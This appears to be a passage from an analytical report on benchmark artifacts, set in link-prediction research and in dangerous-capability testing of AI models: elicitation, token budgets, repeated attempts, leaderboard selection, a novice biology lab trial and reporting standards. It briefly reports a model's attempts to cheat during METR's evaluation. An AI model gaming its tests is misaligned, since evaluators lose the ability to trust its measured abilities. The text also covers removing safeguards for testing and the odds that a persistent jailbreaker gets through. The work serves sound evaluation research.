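Ruffinelli, Broscheit and Gemulla (2020), in *You Can Teach an Old Dog New Tricks!*, avoided the leak by using FB15k-237 and WN18RR. They tuned five models in the same way. For each combination of training method and loss function (the formula that training minimizes), they tried 30 settings spread evenly over a large range. This gave about 200 settings for most models and 60 for TransE, which works with fewer combinations. They then ran 20 more trials starting from the best setting, chose the setting with the best validation score, and only then scored it on the test set.

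| MRR on FB15k-237 | First published | After the search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL (2011) | 0.270 | 0.357 | 0.087 |
| TransE (2013) | 0.294 | 0.313 | 0.019 |
| DistMult (2015) | 0.241 | 0.343 | 0.102 |
| ComplEx (2016) | 0.247 | 0.348 | 0.101 |
| ConvE (2017) | 0.325 | 0.339 | 0.014 |

ConvE fell from first to fourth, and RESCAL, the oldest of the five models, came first, within 0.001 of the best published score for TuckER, a 2019 model. The gap between the best and worst of the five shrank from 0.084 to 0.044. DistMult's Hits@10 rose from 41.9% to 53.1%, so careful tuning helps it considerably even without leaked answers.

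The low first scores for DistMult and ComplEx came from Dettmers and colleagues' paper proposing ConvE. ConvE itself gained little from the search, presumably because its inventors had already tuned it well. This is what we would expect if researchers work harder on their own model, though it does not show that anybody did so deliberately. TransE is a partial exception, because its first score on this dataset also came from a paper proposing a rival model, ConvKB, yet the search improved it by only 0.019.

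The search may have been unfair to TransE, which got less than a third as many trials as the other models. Ruffinelli and colleagues mention that another group had reached 0.333 with TransE. Giving every model the same number of trials doesn't guarantee equal tuning either, because a model with more settings needs more trials to find good values for them.

Much of the improvement came from cross-entropy, a loss function that Kadlec and colleagues had used in 2017. The best setting for every model on both datasets used it. On the FB15k-237 validation set, the best ComplEx model without cross-entropy scored 0.038 lower than the best with it, and the best TransE model scored 0.071 lower. Papers had often introduced newer models together with newer training methods, and Ruffinelli and colleagues suggest that these methods may account for much of the progress credited to the models' designs.

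### Elicitation

In tests of current AI models, the counterpart of tuning is elicitation, which is everything testers do to bring out a model's full ability, including prompts, tools, fine-tuning, budget and repeated attempts. Link-prediction researchers tune how a model is trained, whereas testers usually receive a model that somebody else has trained and can change only how it works on the task. In both cases, a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the researchers or testers put in too little effort.

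A model's scaffold supplies its prompts and tools. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, such as browsing websites and reading files. One was a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Another had the model write a plan before using any tools. The third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Five models attempted each question three times with each scaffold.

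On the harder questions, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds was 28 points, excluding runs affected by a software defect. Counting crashed runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, because the defect mostly affected the two better scaffolds. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points. Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models tested, gained the most from the structured scaffolds on these questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold.

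One weakness of the experiment is that the models ran with reasoning switched off. Another is that the simple loop had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may account for part of the 28-point gap. Even if the three scaffolds were equally good, chance would produce some gap between the highest and lowest scores. But the interval for the simple loop did not overlap with those for the other two, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

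METR (2026) found no such effect when it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex in February. Anthropic and OpenAI have optimized these products for their own models, and METR compared them with its usual general-purpose scaffolds. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. METR suggests that the products are built for a human who checks in on the work, whereas its tests run without one. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to respond.

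The two results are compatible. A poor match between scaffold and task can greatly lower a model's score, but METR's scaffolds already suited its tasks, so a specialized product could add little. Starace also notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main study of task length, and less on the rest. METR treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds.

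Getting past refusals is also part of elicitation. Outside testers need a helpful-only version from the developer, unless they have the model's weights and can fine-tune the refusals away themselves. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version, evidently one without the usual safeguards. It also received access to the model's raw reasoning and a setup guide for the Codex harness. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. Even with the extra access and guidance, the measurement depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

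### Token budgets

A tester has to decide how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model may use before the run stops. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured what evaluations miss under the usual limits. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than published evaluations typically allow, summarized the history whenever it grew too long, and let the models submit any number of answers.

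| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget | Tested budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

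The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems. HealthBench scores barely rose with a token budget more than 600 times as large, so extra tokens do not always help. AISI, where several of the researchers work, thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or testing an exploit.

The gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. In the table above, results on the same benchmarks hardly improve, because the comparison starts from the highest budget in common use. Both results can be right, but a reader who sees only one would misjudge how much budgets matter.

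The largest effects are in cybersecurity. AISI summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in the suite only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

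According to AISI, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which matter most in judging whether a model could carry out a serious attack. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

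Newer models also make better use of a large token budget, as AISI and the security company Irregular had found in March, so a low cap makes progress look slower than it is. AISI had estimated that the cybersecurity horizon doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, which would cut the doubling time to about 2.9 months. The two estimates cover slightly different periods, however.

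AISI still keeps the low cap for some purposes, because without it the models solve too many tasks for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The cap makes models comparable, but a government that wants to know what an attacker could do needs the result at the higher budget.

On software tasks, by contrast, METR found that quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the time horizon. The original budget was probably large enough for those tasks and for a model of that age. Plotting the score against the budget would show whether it was. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, the final score is only a lower bound. AISI made a similar caveat about GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy network.

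### Repeated attempts

By the formula used earlier for the hacking tasks, a 5% chance of success per try becomes 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, over ten independent tries. An average success rate of 5% does not guarantee that, because it can come from quite different sets of tasks:

| What lies behind an average of 5% | Share solved within ten tries |
|---|---|
| Every task has a 5% chance | 40% |
| Half the tasks have a 10% chance, half have none | 33% |
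| The model always solves one task in twenty and never the rest | 5% |

Testers can't tell these cases apart by running each task once, so those who want to know what persistence would achieve have to make repeated attempts. The same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks, where a safeguard that stops 95% of attempts may fairly soon let through an attacker who keeps trying.

The benefit of extra attempts also depends on recognizing the successful one. In one condition of the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. In the other, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, at 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, perhaps because running the code can show whether it works. *Evaluating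 Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that extra attempts raised the theoretical maximum more than the practical result, because agents were bad at identifying their best attempt.

Even the scores without feedback are generous, because they count a task as solved if any submission was right, regardless of which one the model would have chosen. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

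The relevant score depends on the harm. The score with feedback is the better guide for hacking, where the result is visible at once. Someone following a laboratory procedure may wait days to learn that a step has failed, and each attempt uses up materials, so the score from one attempt, or from a few without feedback, is more realistic.

A tester with a fixed number of tokens can use them on one long run or several short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared the two using Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Drawing ten times as many independent samples gains exactly 400 points, because the best of the larger set beats the best of the smaller one ten times out of eleven. Agents in a single long run kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but eventually gained less than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Beyond that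 point, splitting the tokens among separate attempts worked better, so a test that allows only one long run may understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

### Choosing the best of several variants

Repeated attempts also happen at the level of whole models. A developer may test several versions of a new model and publish only the best score. Suppose that ten versions are equally good and their scores vary by luck around the same mean, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The chance that all ten fall below the mean plus zσ is

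Φ(z)¹⁰

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This reaches one half when Φ(z) is 0.933, which happens at z = 1.5. The best of ten equal versions is therefore as likely as not to score at least 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. Its average lead is very nearly the same, 1.54.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two replies from anonymous models. They found that the organizers had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the period before it released Llama 4. The policy was not public, and no academic laboratory used it in the months they studied.

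To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The intervals around these scores were about 21 points each way. If they are 95% intervals, σ is about 11 points, and luck alone would be worth this much:

| Equal versions tested | Average lead of the best, in σ | In Arena points |
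|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |

Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the best one raises the score more. Two different versions of another model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated a family of variants, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, so neither figure is reliable.

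The part of the gain that comes from higher quality is genuine if the company releases the version it tested. Trying several candidates and keeping the best is ordinary engineering, and Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has valid uses. But the part that comes from luck disappears on the next test. Singh and colleagues also point out that nothing guaranteed customers could use the version on the leaderboard. Many of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

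Ruffinelli and colleagues avoided this problem when choosing among hundreds of settings because they selected on the validation set and reported the score on the test set. A leaderboard could do something similar by discarding the winner's first votes and collecting new ones.

On a dangerous-capability test, a selective developer would choose the version with the lowest score. If the scores of ten equally capable versions varied independently by 8 points, the typical error on a 40-task test, the lowest would on average be about 12 points below the mean of the ten. These studies contain no evidence that a developer has done this, but readers could not rule it out from a single published score.

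### The 153-novice laboratory trial

Some dangerous-capability tests compare people who have AI with people who do not. The people without AI are the baseline, so the effort and help they get matter as much as the tuning of DistMult did.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, 81% of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

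The participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

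| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The first was unlikely to be, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, or a rise in the success rate from about 7% to 12%.

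Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both slight harm and a large benefit, but it makes a tenfold increase very implausible for these people and these models. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

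The trial also measured elicitation by novices, which may be much weaker than that by experts. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a dish of cells is an obvious thing to ask about. However, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

How far the result applies to later models depends on why the participants failed. On the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which a better model could correct. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests much of the difficulty came from handling equipment and judging cells by eye. A better model would help less with that, unless it also got better at watching and guiding people as they work.

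The null result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because most participants used models from the middle of 2025 and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. The researchers warn against using the trial to estimate worst-case risk. The result does not contradict Anthropic's decision to treat Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with a basic technical background, although the trial tested roughly that group. It is better evidence that a model's high score on written biology questions need not mean that a novice using it can succeed in a laboratory.

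Later trials may have trouble finding a fair comparison group. METR had this problem in an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers. In February, METR (2026) reported that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the developers who benefit most from AI stay away, the measured speedup will be too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered. It considers the new data an unreliable signal.

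### Who benefits from low effort

Too little effort always lowers the score of whatever receives it, but the effect on the conclusion depends on the comparison.

| Test | What gets too little effort | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| New model against a rival | The rival | New model looks better than it is |
| New model against its predecessor | The predecessor | Progress looks faster |
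| Several generations under one low cap | All, but the newest loses most | Progress looks slower |
| Dangerous-capability test | The tested model | False reassurance |
| Jailbreak test | The simulated attacker | Model looks safer than it is |
| Trial with novices | The group without AI | False alarm |
| Trial with novices | The group with AI | False reassurance |

A developer has a strong incentive to elicit strong performance from its own model on an ordinary benchmark, as OpenAI did on ARC-AGI-3, but less incentive to do so on a dangerous-capability test. Readers can check for a difference in effort by comparing how the developer ran the two kinds of test. If it ran the model at maximum effort with tools for the scores in its launch announcement, but allowed one short attempt on the dangerous-capability tests, the dangerous-capability scores are for a weaker system than the one on sale.

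Academic researchers can also put too little effort into testing a model, even without a commercial motive. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that the median paper evaluating language models in fields such as medicine, law and education tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap was 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave their test dates, so the larger figure depends partly on estimated dates. Of the full articles about reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor or legislator who relied on these abstracts would tend to underestimate current models.

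Adding effort can overcorrect, because a test can also assume an attacker with more money and skill than anyone is likely to have. McFadyen and colleagues want the low end of the curve reported as well, since it shows what people with few resources could do. The appropriate budget also changes after a model's release. As token prices fall, a small group may be able to afford a run that only a government could afford at release, even though the model has not changed.

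## How corrections spread among link-prediction researchers

Link-prediction researchers found the main faults in their tests within a few years, but some kept using the faulty versions long afterwards. The best-documented cases are the leaked answers in FB15k and WN18, and the ranking of tied scores.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Bordes and colleagues publish FB15k and WN18 |
| 2015 | Toutanova and Chen report the leaked answers and make FB15k-237 |
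| 2017 | Kadlec and colleagues tune DistMult on FB15k without discussing the leak |
| 2018 | The paper introducing WN18RR, first posted in 2017, appears at a conference |
| Before 2020 | Commenters point out tied scores in public reviews for the ICLR 2019 conference, and ConvKB's in particular on GitHub |
| 2020 | The ACL conference accepts the paper by Sun and colleagues, first posted in 2019 |

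The leak in FB15k took two years to find. In March 2020, Rossi and Matinata's *Knowledge Graph Embeddings* warned of the leak but reported that FB15k was still the most commonly used link-prediction dataset. The paper notes that Bordes and colleagues had not set out to define a full benchmark. FB15k became the standard because most of the models that TransE inspired were tested on the same data with the same measures. Anyone who switched to FB15k-237 early would have had few published scores to compare with.

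Fixing the ranking of ties took little work. Nguyen, ConvKB's first author, complained on GitHub that Sun and colleagues had only changed a line of code. In the same discussion, titled *a problem in the eval.py*, one user asked whether the script was now safe for evaluating methods derived from ConvKB, and another warned that it still had the same problem. Anyone who reused the script without seeing that exchange would have got the same optimistic rankings.

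### Old protocols in 2025 and 2026

Gastinger, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2025), in *CountTRuCoLa*, proposed a rule-based method for forecasting events in temporal knowledge graphs. They described 31 earlier methods but compared their own with only 11 of them, plus two simple baselines. They explained why they left out the other 20:

| Main reason for exclusion | Methods |
|---|---|
| No code to reproduce the results | 8 |
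| No scores with time-aware filtering | 3 |
| Works only when forecasting several steps ahead | 3 |
| Different datasets or versions of them | 3 |
| Best-case ranking of ties | 1 |
| Unclear which filter the results used | 1 |
| Different task | 1 |

INFER, the method with best-case ties, appeared in 2025. Gastinger and colleagues reject it, citing a conference paper that Sun and colleagues published five years earlier. HERLN, also from 2025, is the method with the unclear filter. Its paper doesn't specify the setting, and its code computes both raw and time-aware scores but fails to run. Gastinger and colleagues opened GitHub issues and wrote to HERLN's authors, but got no reply. Li and colleagues, who developed one of the three methods without time-aware scores, reported only raw scores.

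The ranking rule was a reason not to compare scores for five of the 31 methods, though missing code was a more frequent obstacle. This count is only a rough guide to how common ranking-rule problems are, because it covers one branch of the field and a raw score is not wrong if the paper labels it.

Leaky datasets also remain in use. In *Enhancing PyKEEN with Multiple Negative Sampling Solutions for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models*, d'Amato, Diliso and colleagues (2025) added new methods of making false training triples to PyKEEN, a popular software library for link prediction. They tested the methods with twelve models on FB15k and WN18, which they call "canonical benchmarks", and do not mention the leak. They mainly wanted to show that the software works, and a leaky dataset is good enough for that. But they also report which methods did well on FB15k, and their ranking might change on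 clean data. They cite the speed of working with small datasets, although FB15k-237 and WN18RR are smaller.

Some researchers also still rank answers against a sample of candidates. Khani, Hasheminejad and colleagues (2026), in *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, ranked each right answer against 50 randomly chosen entities "for computational efficiency". Sampling made sense for GraIL, a 2020 model that extracts and analyses a separate piece of the graph for every candidate triple. The newer model computes a vector for each entity and compares them with TransE's distance formula, which takes little computation. The largest graph in the paper's statistics has 12,142 entities, so a full ranking should have been feasible. Khani and colleagues did adopt another correction by including three recent datasets designed to reduce the overlap between training and test graphs.

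### Stated tie rules and full rankings

De Bellis, Bufi and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Less yet Type-Aware Inductive Link Prediction with Pretrained Language Models*, also rank against 50 sampled triples, but they state and defend their pessimistic tie policy. They argue that breaking ties at random can overestimate a model on sparse graphs, where a lack of information leads to many ties, and that a pool of only 50 makes this worse.

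Most of the problem they describe comes from the small pool. With random placement, a null model that gives all 51 candidates the same score has an expected Hits@10 of 19.6% and an MRR of 0.089. In a full ranking on FB15k-237, those figures fall to 0.07% and 0.0007. Worst-case ranking cuts the null model's Hits@10 to zero even with 51 candidates, but it doesn't reduce the inflation of scores that aren't tied. It may also favour the researchers' own model, which uses extra information about each entity from a language model and so probably produces fewer ties than GraIL, one of its rivals. Readers can allow for this because the paper states its tie-breaking rule.

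Demirci and Singh (2026), in *Concorde*, changed more of the protocol, though for graphs whose links have no labels. They shuffle the candidates so that ties fall in random order, rank the hidden links against all unlinked pairs, and run the competing methods under the same protocol. This takes so much computation that two older methods have no score on one citation network: SEAL would need over 1,000 hours per run, and BUDDY ran out of memory. They report that their method did worse than the best older one on a network of drug interactions, with an average precision of 42.3% against 46.9%. They also disclose a small leak in their own training procedure and estimate its effect at no more than 0.44 points.

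Researchers working on temporal graphs found a way to change protocols while keeping new results comparable with older ones. *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting with Neural ODE* (2021) called the static filter inappropriate for such data but still reported static-filtered scores alongside raw and time-aware ones. Readers could therefore compare the new model with an older one under whichever rule the older paper had used.

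*Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting under Distribution Shifts* (2026) added random guessing, two simple heuristics and an "oracle" to its comparison. The oracle uses the probabilities that generated the data, but not the links that were drawn from them. No model could beat its score on average over many runs. This upper limit can be calculated only because the data are artificial.

### Copied result tables

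Khani and colleagues took the scores of all competing methods from the original papers. They acknowledge that the number of wrong candidates may differ between papers, but consider the comparison meaningful because every paper reports Hits@10 on the same datasets. Using the same metric and datasets is not enough to make the scores comparable, because random guessing has an expected Hits@10 of 19.6% against 50 wrong candidates and 2.0% against 500.

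Even with the same dataset and filtered ranking, a copied score depends heavily on its source. Published scores for TransE on FB15k differ by 40 points:

| Source | TransE's Hits@10 on FB15k |
|---|---|
| Bordes and colleagues (2013) | 47.1% |
| Akrami and colleagues (2020) | 62.4% |
| Rossi and Matinata (2020) | 75.7% |
| Rossi and colleagues (2020) | 84.7% |
| Peng and Zhang (2020) | 87.4% |

A new model that scored 80% would beat TransE by 33 points if its authors copied the first figure, but trail it by 7 points if they copied the last.

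Researchers have understandable reasons to copy a rival model's published scores instead of re-running it. In the large comparison by Rossi and colleagues, training one model on one dataset took from about an hour to 200 or 300 hours. Often there is no code to run. Copying can also look more neutral than a re-run, since nobody can accuse the researchers of tuning a rival badly. But the copied figure may be years out of date. One of ConvKB's critics on GitHub told Nguyen that the scores for ComplEx were outdated and pointed to newer code. Rossi and colleagues used a version of ComplEx from the same research group's repository and got an MRR of 0.349 on FB15k-237, compared with the first published figure of 0.247.

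Copying an inflated score also makes a sound new model look like a failure. Researchers who accepted CapsE's published score on FB15k-237 without checking it had an incentive to use the same lenient ranking method or to leave CapsE out of their comparisons.

Gastinger and colleagues found a milder case when they ran the published code for DiMNet on ICEWS14, a dataset of political events. They got an MRR of 0.414, while the original paper had reported 0.457. Their own model scored 0.450, so copying the original figure would have put DiMNet ahead. They could not find the cause but suspect undocumented settings, in which case the lower score may understate DiMNet's performance. They copied most of their other baseline scores from two earlier studies that had each tested many methods under a common protocol, which is much safer than collecting scores from the original papers.

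### Which remedies worked

Critical papers gave other researchers grounds to reject a result, as Gastinger and colleagues did with INFER. But these papers depend on every author and reviewer reading and acting on them.

A replacement dataset requires less of its users, because anyone who tests on FB15k-237 avoids the inverse relations without needing to know about them. But the old dataset remains available, and d'Amato and colleagues supply ready-to-use copies of FB15k and WN18 with their software. Researchers may also object to the replacement itself. Rossi and Matinata call the cleaning of FB15k-237 biased because it prevents anyone from testing whether a model has learned useful patterns, such as that "has child" is the inverse of "has father".

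Shared software libraries spread corrected ranking code to people who have never thought about ties. Some of the critics helped write these libraries, including Berrendorf and Hoyt for PyKEEN and Ruffinelli and Gemulla for LibKGE. But users still choose the dataset, as the experiments on FB15k show. A library can also spread a fault, since everyone who uses OpenKE's ranking code gets its optimistic tie policy. At least eight libraries are in circulation, so readers learn little about a paper's evaluation protocol from being told that it used "a standard library".

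An official evaluator can standardize the test data, the filter and the candidates together. Gastinger and colleagues used the one from TGB 2.0, a set of temporal-graph benchmarks that Gastinger helped create. On its largest dataset, which has over 1.2 million entities, the evaluator supplies 1,000 wrong candidates for each question, chosen to suit the relation. Scores on that dataset are higher than a full ranking would give, but they are comparable with each other because everyone ranks against the same candidates. For ranking rules, an official evaluator is probably the most effective remedy because researchers need extra effort to depart from it, though this also makes a poor choice harder to undo.

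Large re-runs correct the old scores. Rossi and colleagues trained 16 models and computed their ranks under several tie policies. Most models' scores hardly changed, but those of ConvKB and CapsE changed greatly. Under a fair policy, their MRRs on FB15k-237 were 0.230 and 0.160, close to what Sun and colleagues had found. On YAGO3-10, CapsE had an MRR of 0.000 and a mean rank of 60,676. That is little better than ranking the dataset's roughly 123,000 entities at random, which would give a mean rank of about 61,500.

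Re-runs also involve protocol choices, though. Rossi and colleagues used the original authors' settings where available and tuned the other models by hand, because a full search would have taken too long. Their DistMult reached an MRR of 0.313 on FB15k-237, while Ruffinelli and colleagues got 0.343 with a wider search. Anyone who copies the lower figure also copies the effect of the unequal tuning. In another large re-run, *Bringing Light Into the Dark*, Ali and colleagues re-implemented earlier models in PyKEEN and could not reproduce some published results at all.

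### A field that published its own errors

This history can also be read as a success, because link-prediction researchers found these faults themselves, rather than a regulator or outside auditor. They often did so while proposing their own models, and they published enough detail for others to check the evidence. Dettmers and colleagues exposed the weakness of WN18 in the paper that introduced ConvE, even though ConvE scored very well on it. Gastinger and colleagues report that a simple baseline, which predicts that past events will recur, beat their new method on GDELT, a large dataset of news events (MRR 0.245 versus 0.238).

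The record supports this reading more strongly for finding faults than for eliminating them. It took two years for someone to report the leak in FB15k, and researchers were still publishing new results on the dataset ten years after that report. We don't know what share of the field still uses an old protocol, because we have only a handful of examples from 2025 and 2026.

Correction also depended on access to code and data. Sun and colleagues could recompute ConvKB's ranks because its code was public. Nobody can do the same for the eight forecasting methods that have no public code. Even when data are public, flaws may not be found quickly. The duplicate relations in YAGO3-10, for example, went unnoticed.

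## Which reporting standards catch which artifacts

Readers of a system card seldom have the code or the questions behind its scores, so they depend on what the developer chooses to report. Since 2025, researchers and public bodies have written several standards for what developers should report. Most ask for fuller descriptions, but some of the faults in link prediction would have remained even if the evaluations had been described completely honestly.

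### STREAM

The most detailed standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It sets out 28 criteria in six groups, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

| Group | Criteria | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat and ability each test concerns; which scores would be strong evidence for or against that ability; a sample question and answer |
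| Construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions; answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and who checked it. For human graders: who they were, how they worked, how far they agreed. For an AI grader: the model, its instructions, any check against other graders |
| Elicitation | 3 | Version of the model; active safeguards and attempts to get around them; prompts, tools and budgets |
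| Model performance | 3 | Summary scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | With a human baseline: the participants, their scores, their time and incentives. Without one: the reason, and another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence; what result would have changed it; expected gains in the near future; time allowed for review before release; disagreements |

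A test doesn't normally have to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, a multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet only 20. It skips the six criteria for human and AI graders, which it doesn't need, and the two for tests without a human baseline.

Each criterion has a minimum and a full requirement. For elicitation, the minimum is a list of methods, including prompts and tools, and the full requirement adds details such as token limits and sampling settings. A report earns one point for meeting the full requirement, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. The information must be in the report itself, so a system card gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

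STREAM grades only the reporting of a test, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a badly flawed test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked. Secrecy therefore can't explain every gap, because for some of them a competitor had already published the same kind of information.

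Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies, records that Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. Without that statement, readers could not tell whether the scores came from the released model or from an earlier, possibly weaker version.

### Three other standards

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on their experience of building benchmarks, a survey of best practices, and previously reported problems, then used it to audit ten agent benchmarks. The checklist is meant mainly for people who build benchmarks. Its three parts cover whether a task requires the ability it is supposed to test, whether the grader's verdict matches real success, and what the builders report. The reporting part includes known flaws, advice on interpreting scores and, unlike STREAM,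 the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing.

The US standards agency NIST has written broader guidance, AI 800-2, for automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents it as an initial public draft for voluntary use, with comments due by March 31, 2026. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The draft covers three stages, from defining a test's purpose to analysing and reporting its results. In *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft, Princeton researchers argue that accuracy is not enough and that evaluators should make reliability an objective from the start.

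The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, commit to rigorous, reproducible evaluations. The code's examples of rigour include keeping test data out of training, controlling for spurious correlations, varying the test conditions and inspecting the outputs. Signatories must also elicit as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators. Their reports to the EU's AI Office include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but the public may see only a summary.

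Guidance on testing agents remains scattered, though many of the faults Zhu and colleagues found came from such tests. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, or how to interpret results. For agents, it refers readers to NIST's draft and a protocol by METR.

### Replaying four link-prediction faults

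The table gives a judgement of whether each standard would have exposed each of four faults described earlier, if the standards had existed in the 2010s and link-prediction researchers had followed them.

| Fault | STREAM | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | NIST draft | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse relations in the training data | No | Only if someone looked for shortcuts | Only if someone looked for shortcuts | Only if someone looked for shortcuts |
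| Filter not named | Probably | Probably, through released code | Probably | Probably, to the regulator |
| Optimistic ranking of ties | Only if the authors knew of it | Yes, through a trivial agent | Only through shared code or outputs | Perhaps, through sampled outputs |
| Rival model left untuned | Partly | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

None of STREAM's 28 criteria concerns whether the answers were in the training data. An ordinary question about contamination would not have exposed the inverse relations either. Bordes and colleagues could have truthfully replied that the test triples were not in the training set, even though it contained the same triples reversed. The EU code's wording on spurious correlations is broad enough to cover this, but somebody would still have had to suspect a particular correlation and test for it.

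The easiest fault to catch is an MRR reported without saying whether it is raw or filtered. McCaslin and colleagues note that a label such as "accuracy" may be too vague and that a report should then specify, for example, whether an answer had to match the key exactly. The same reasoning applies to MRR.

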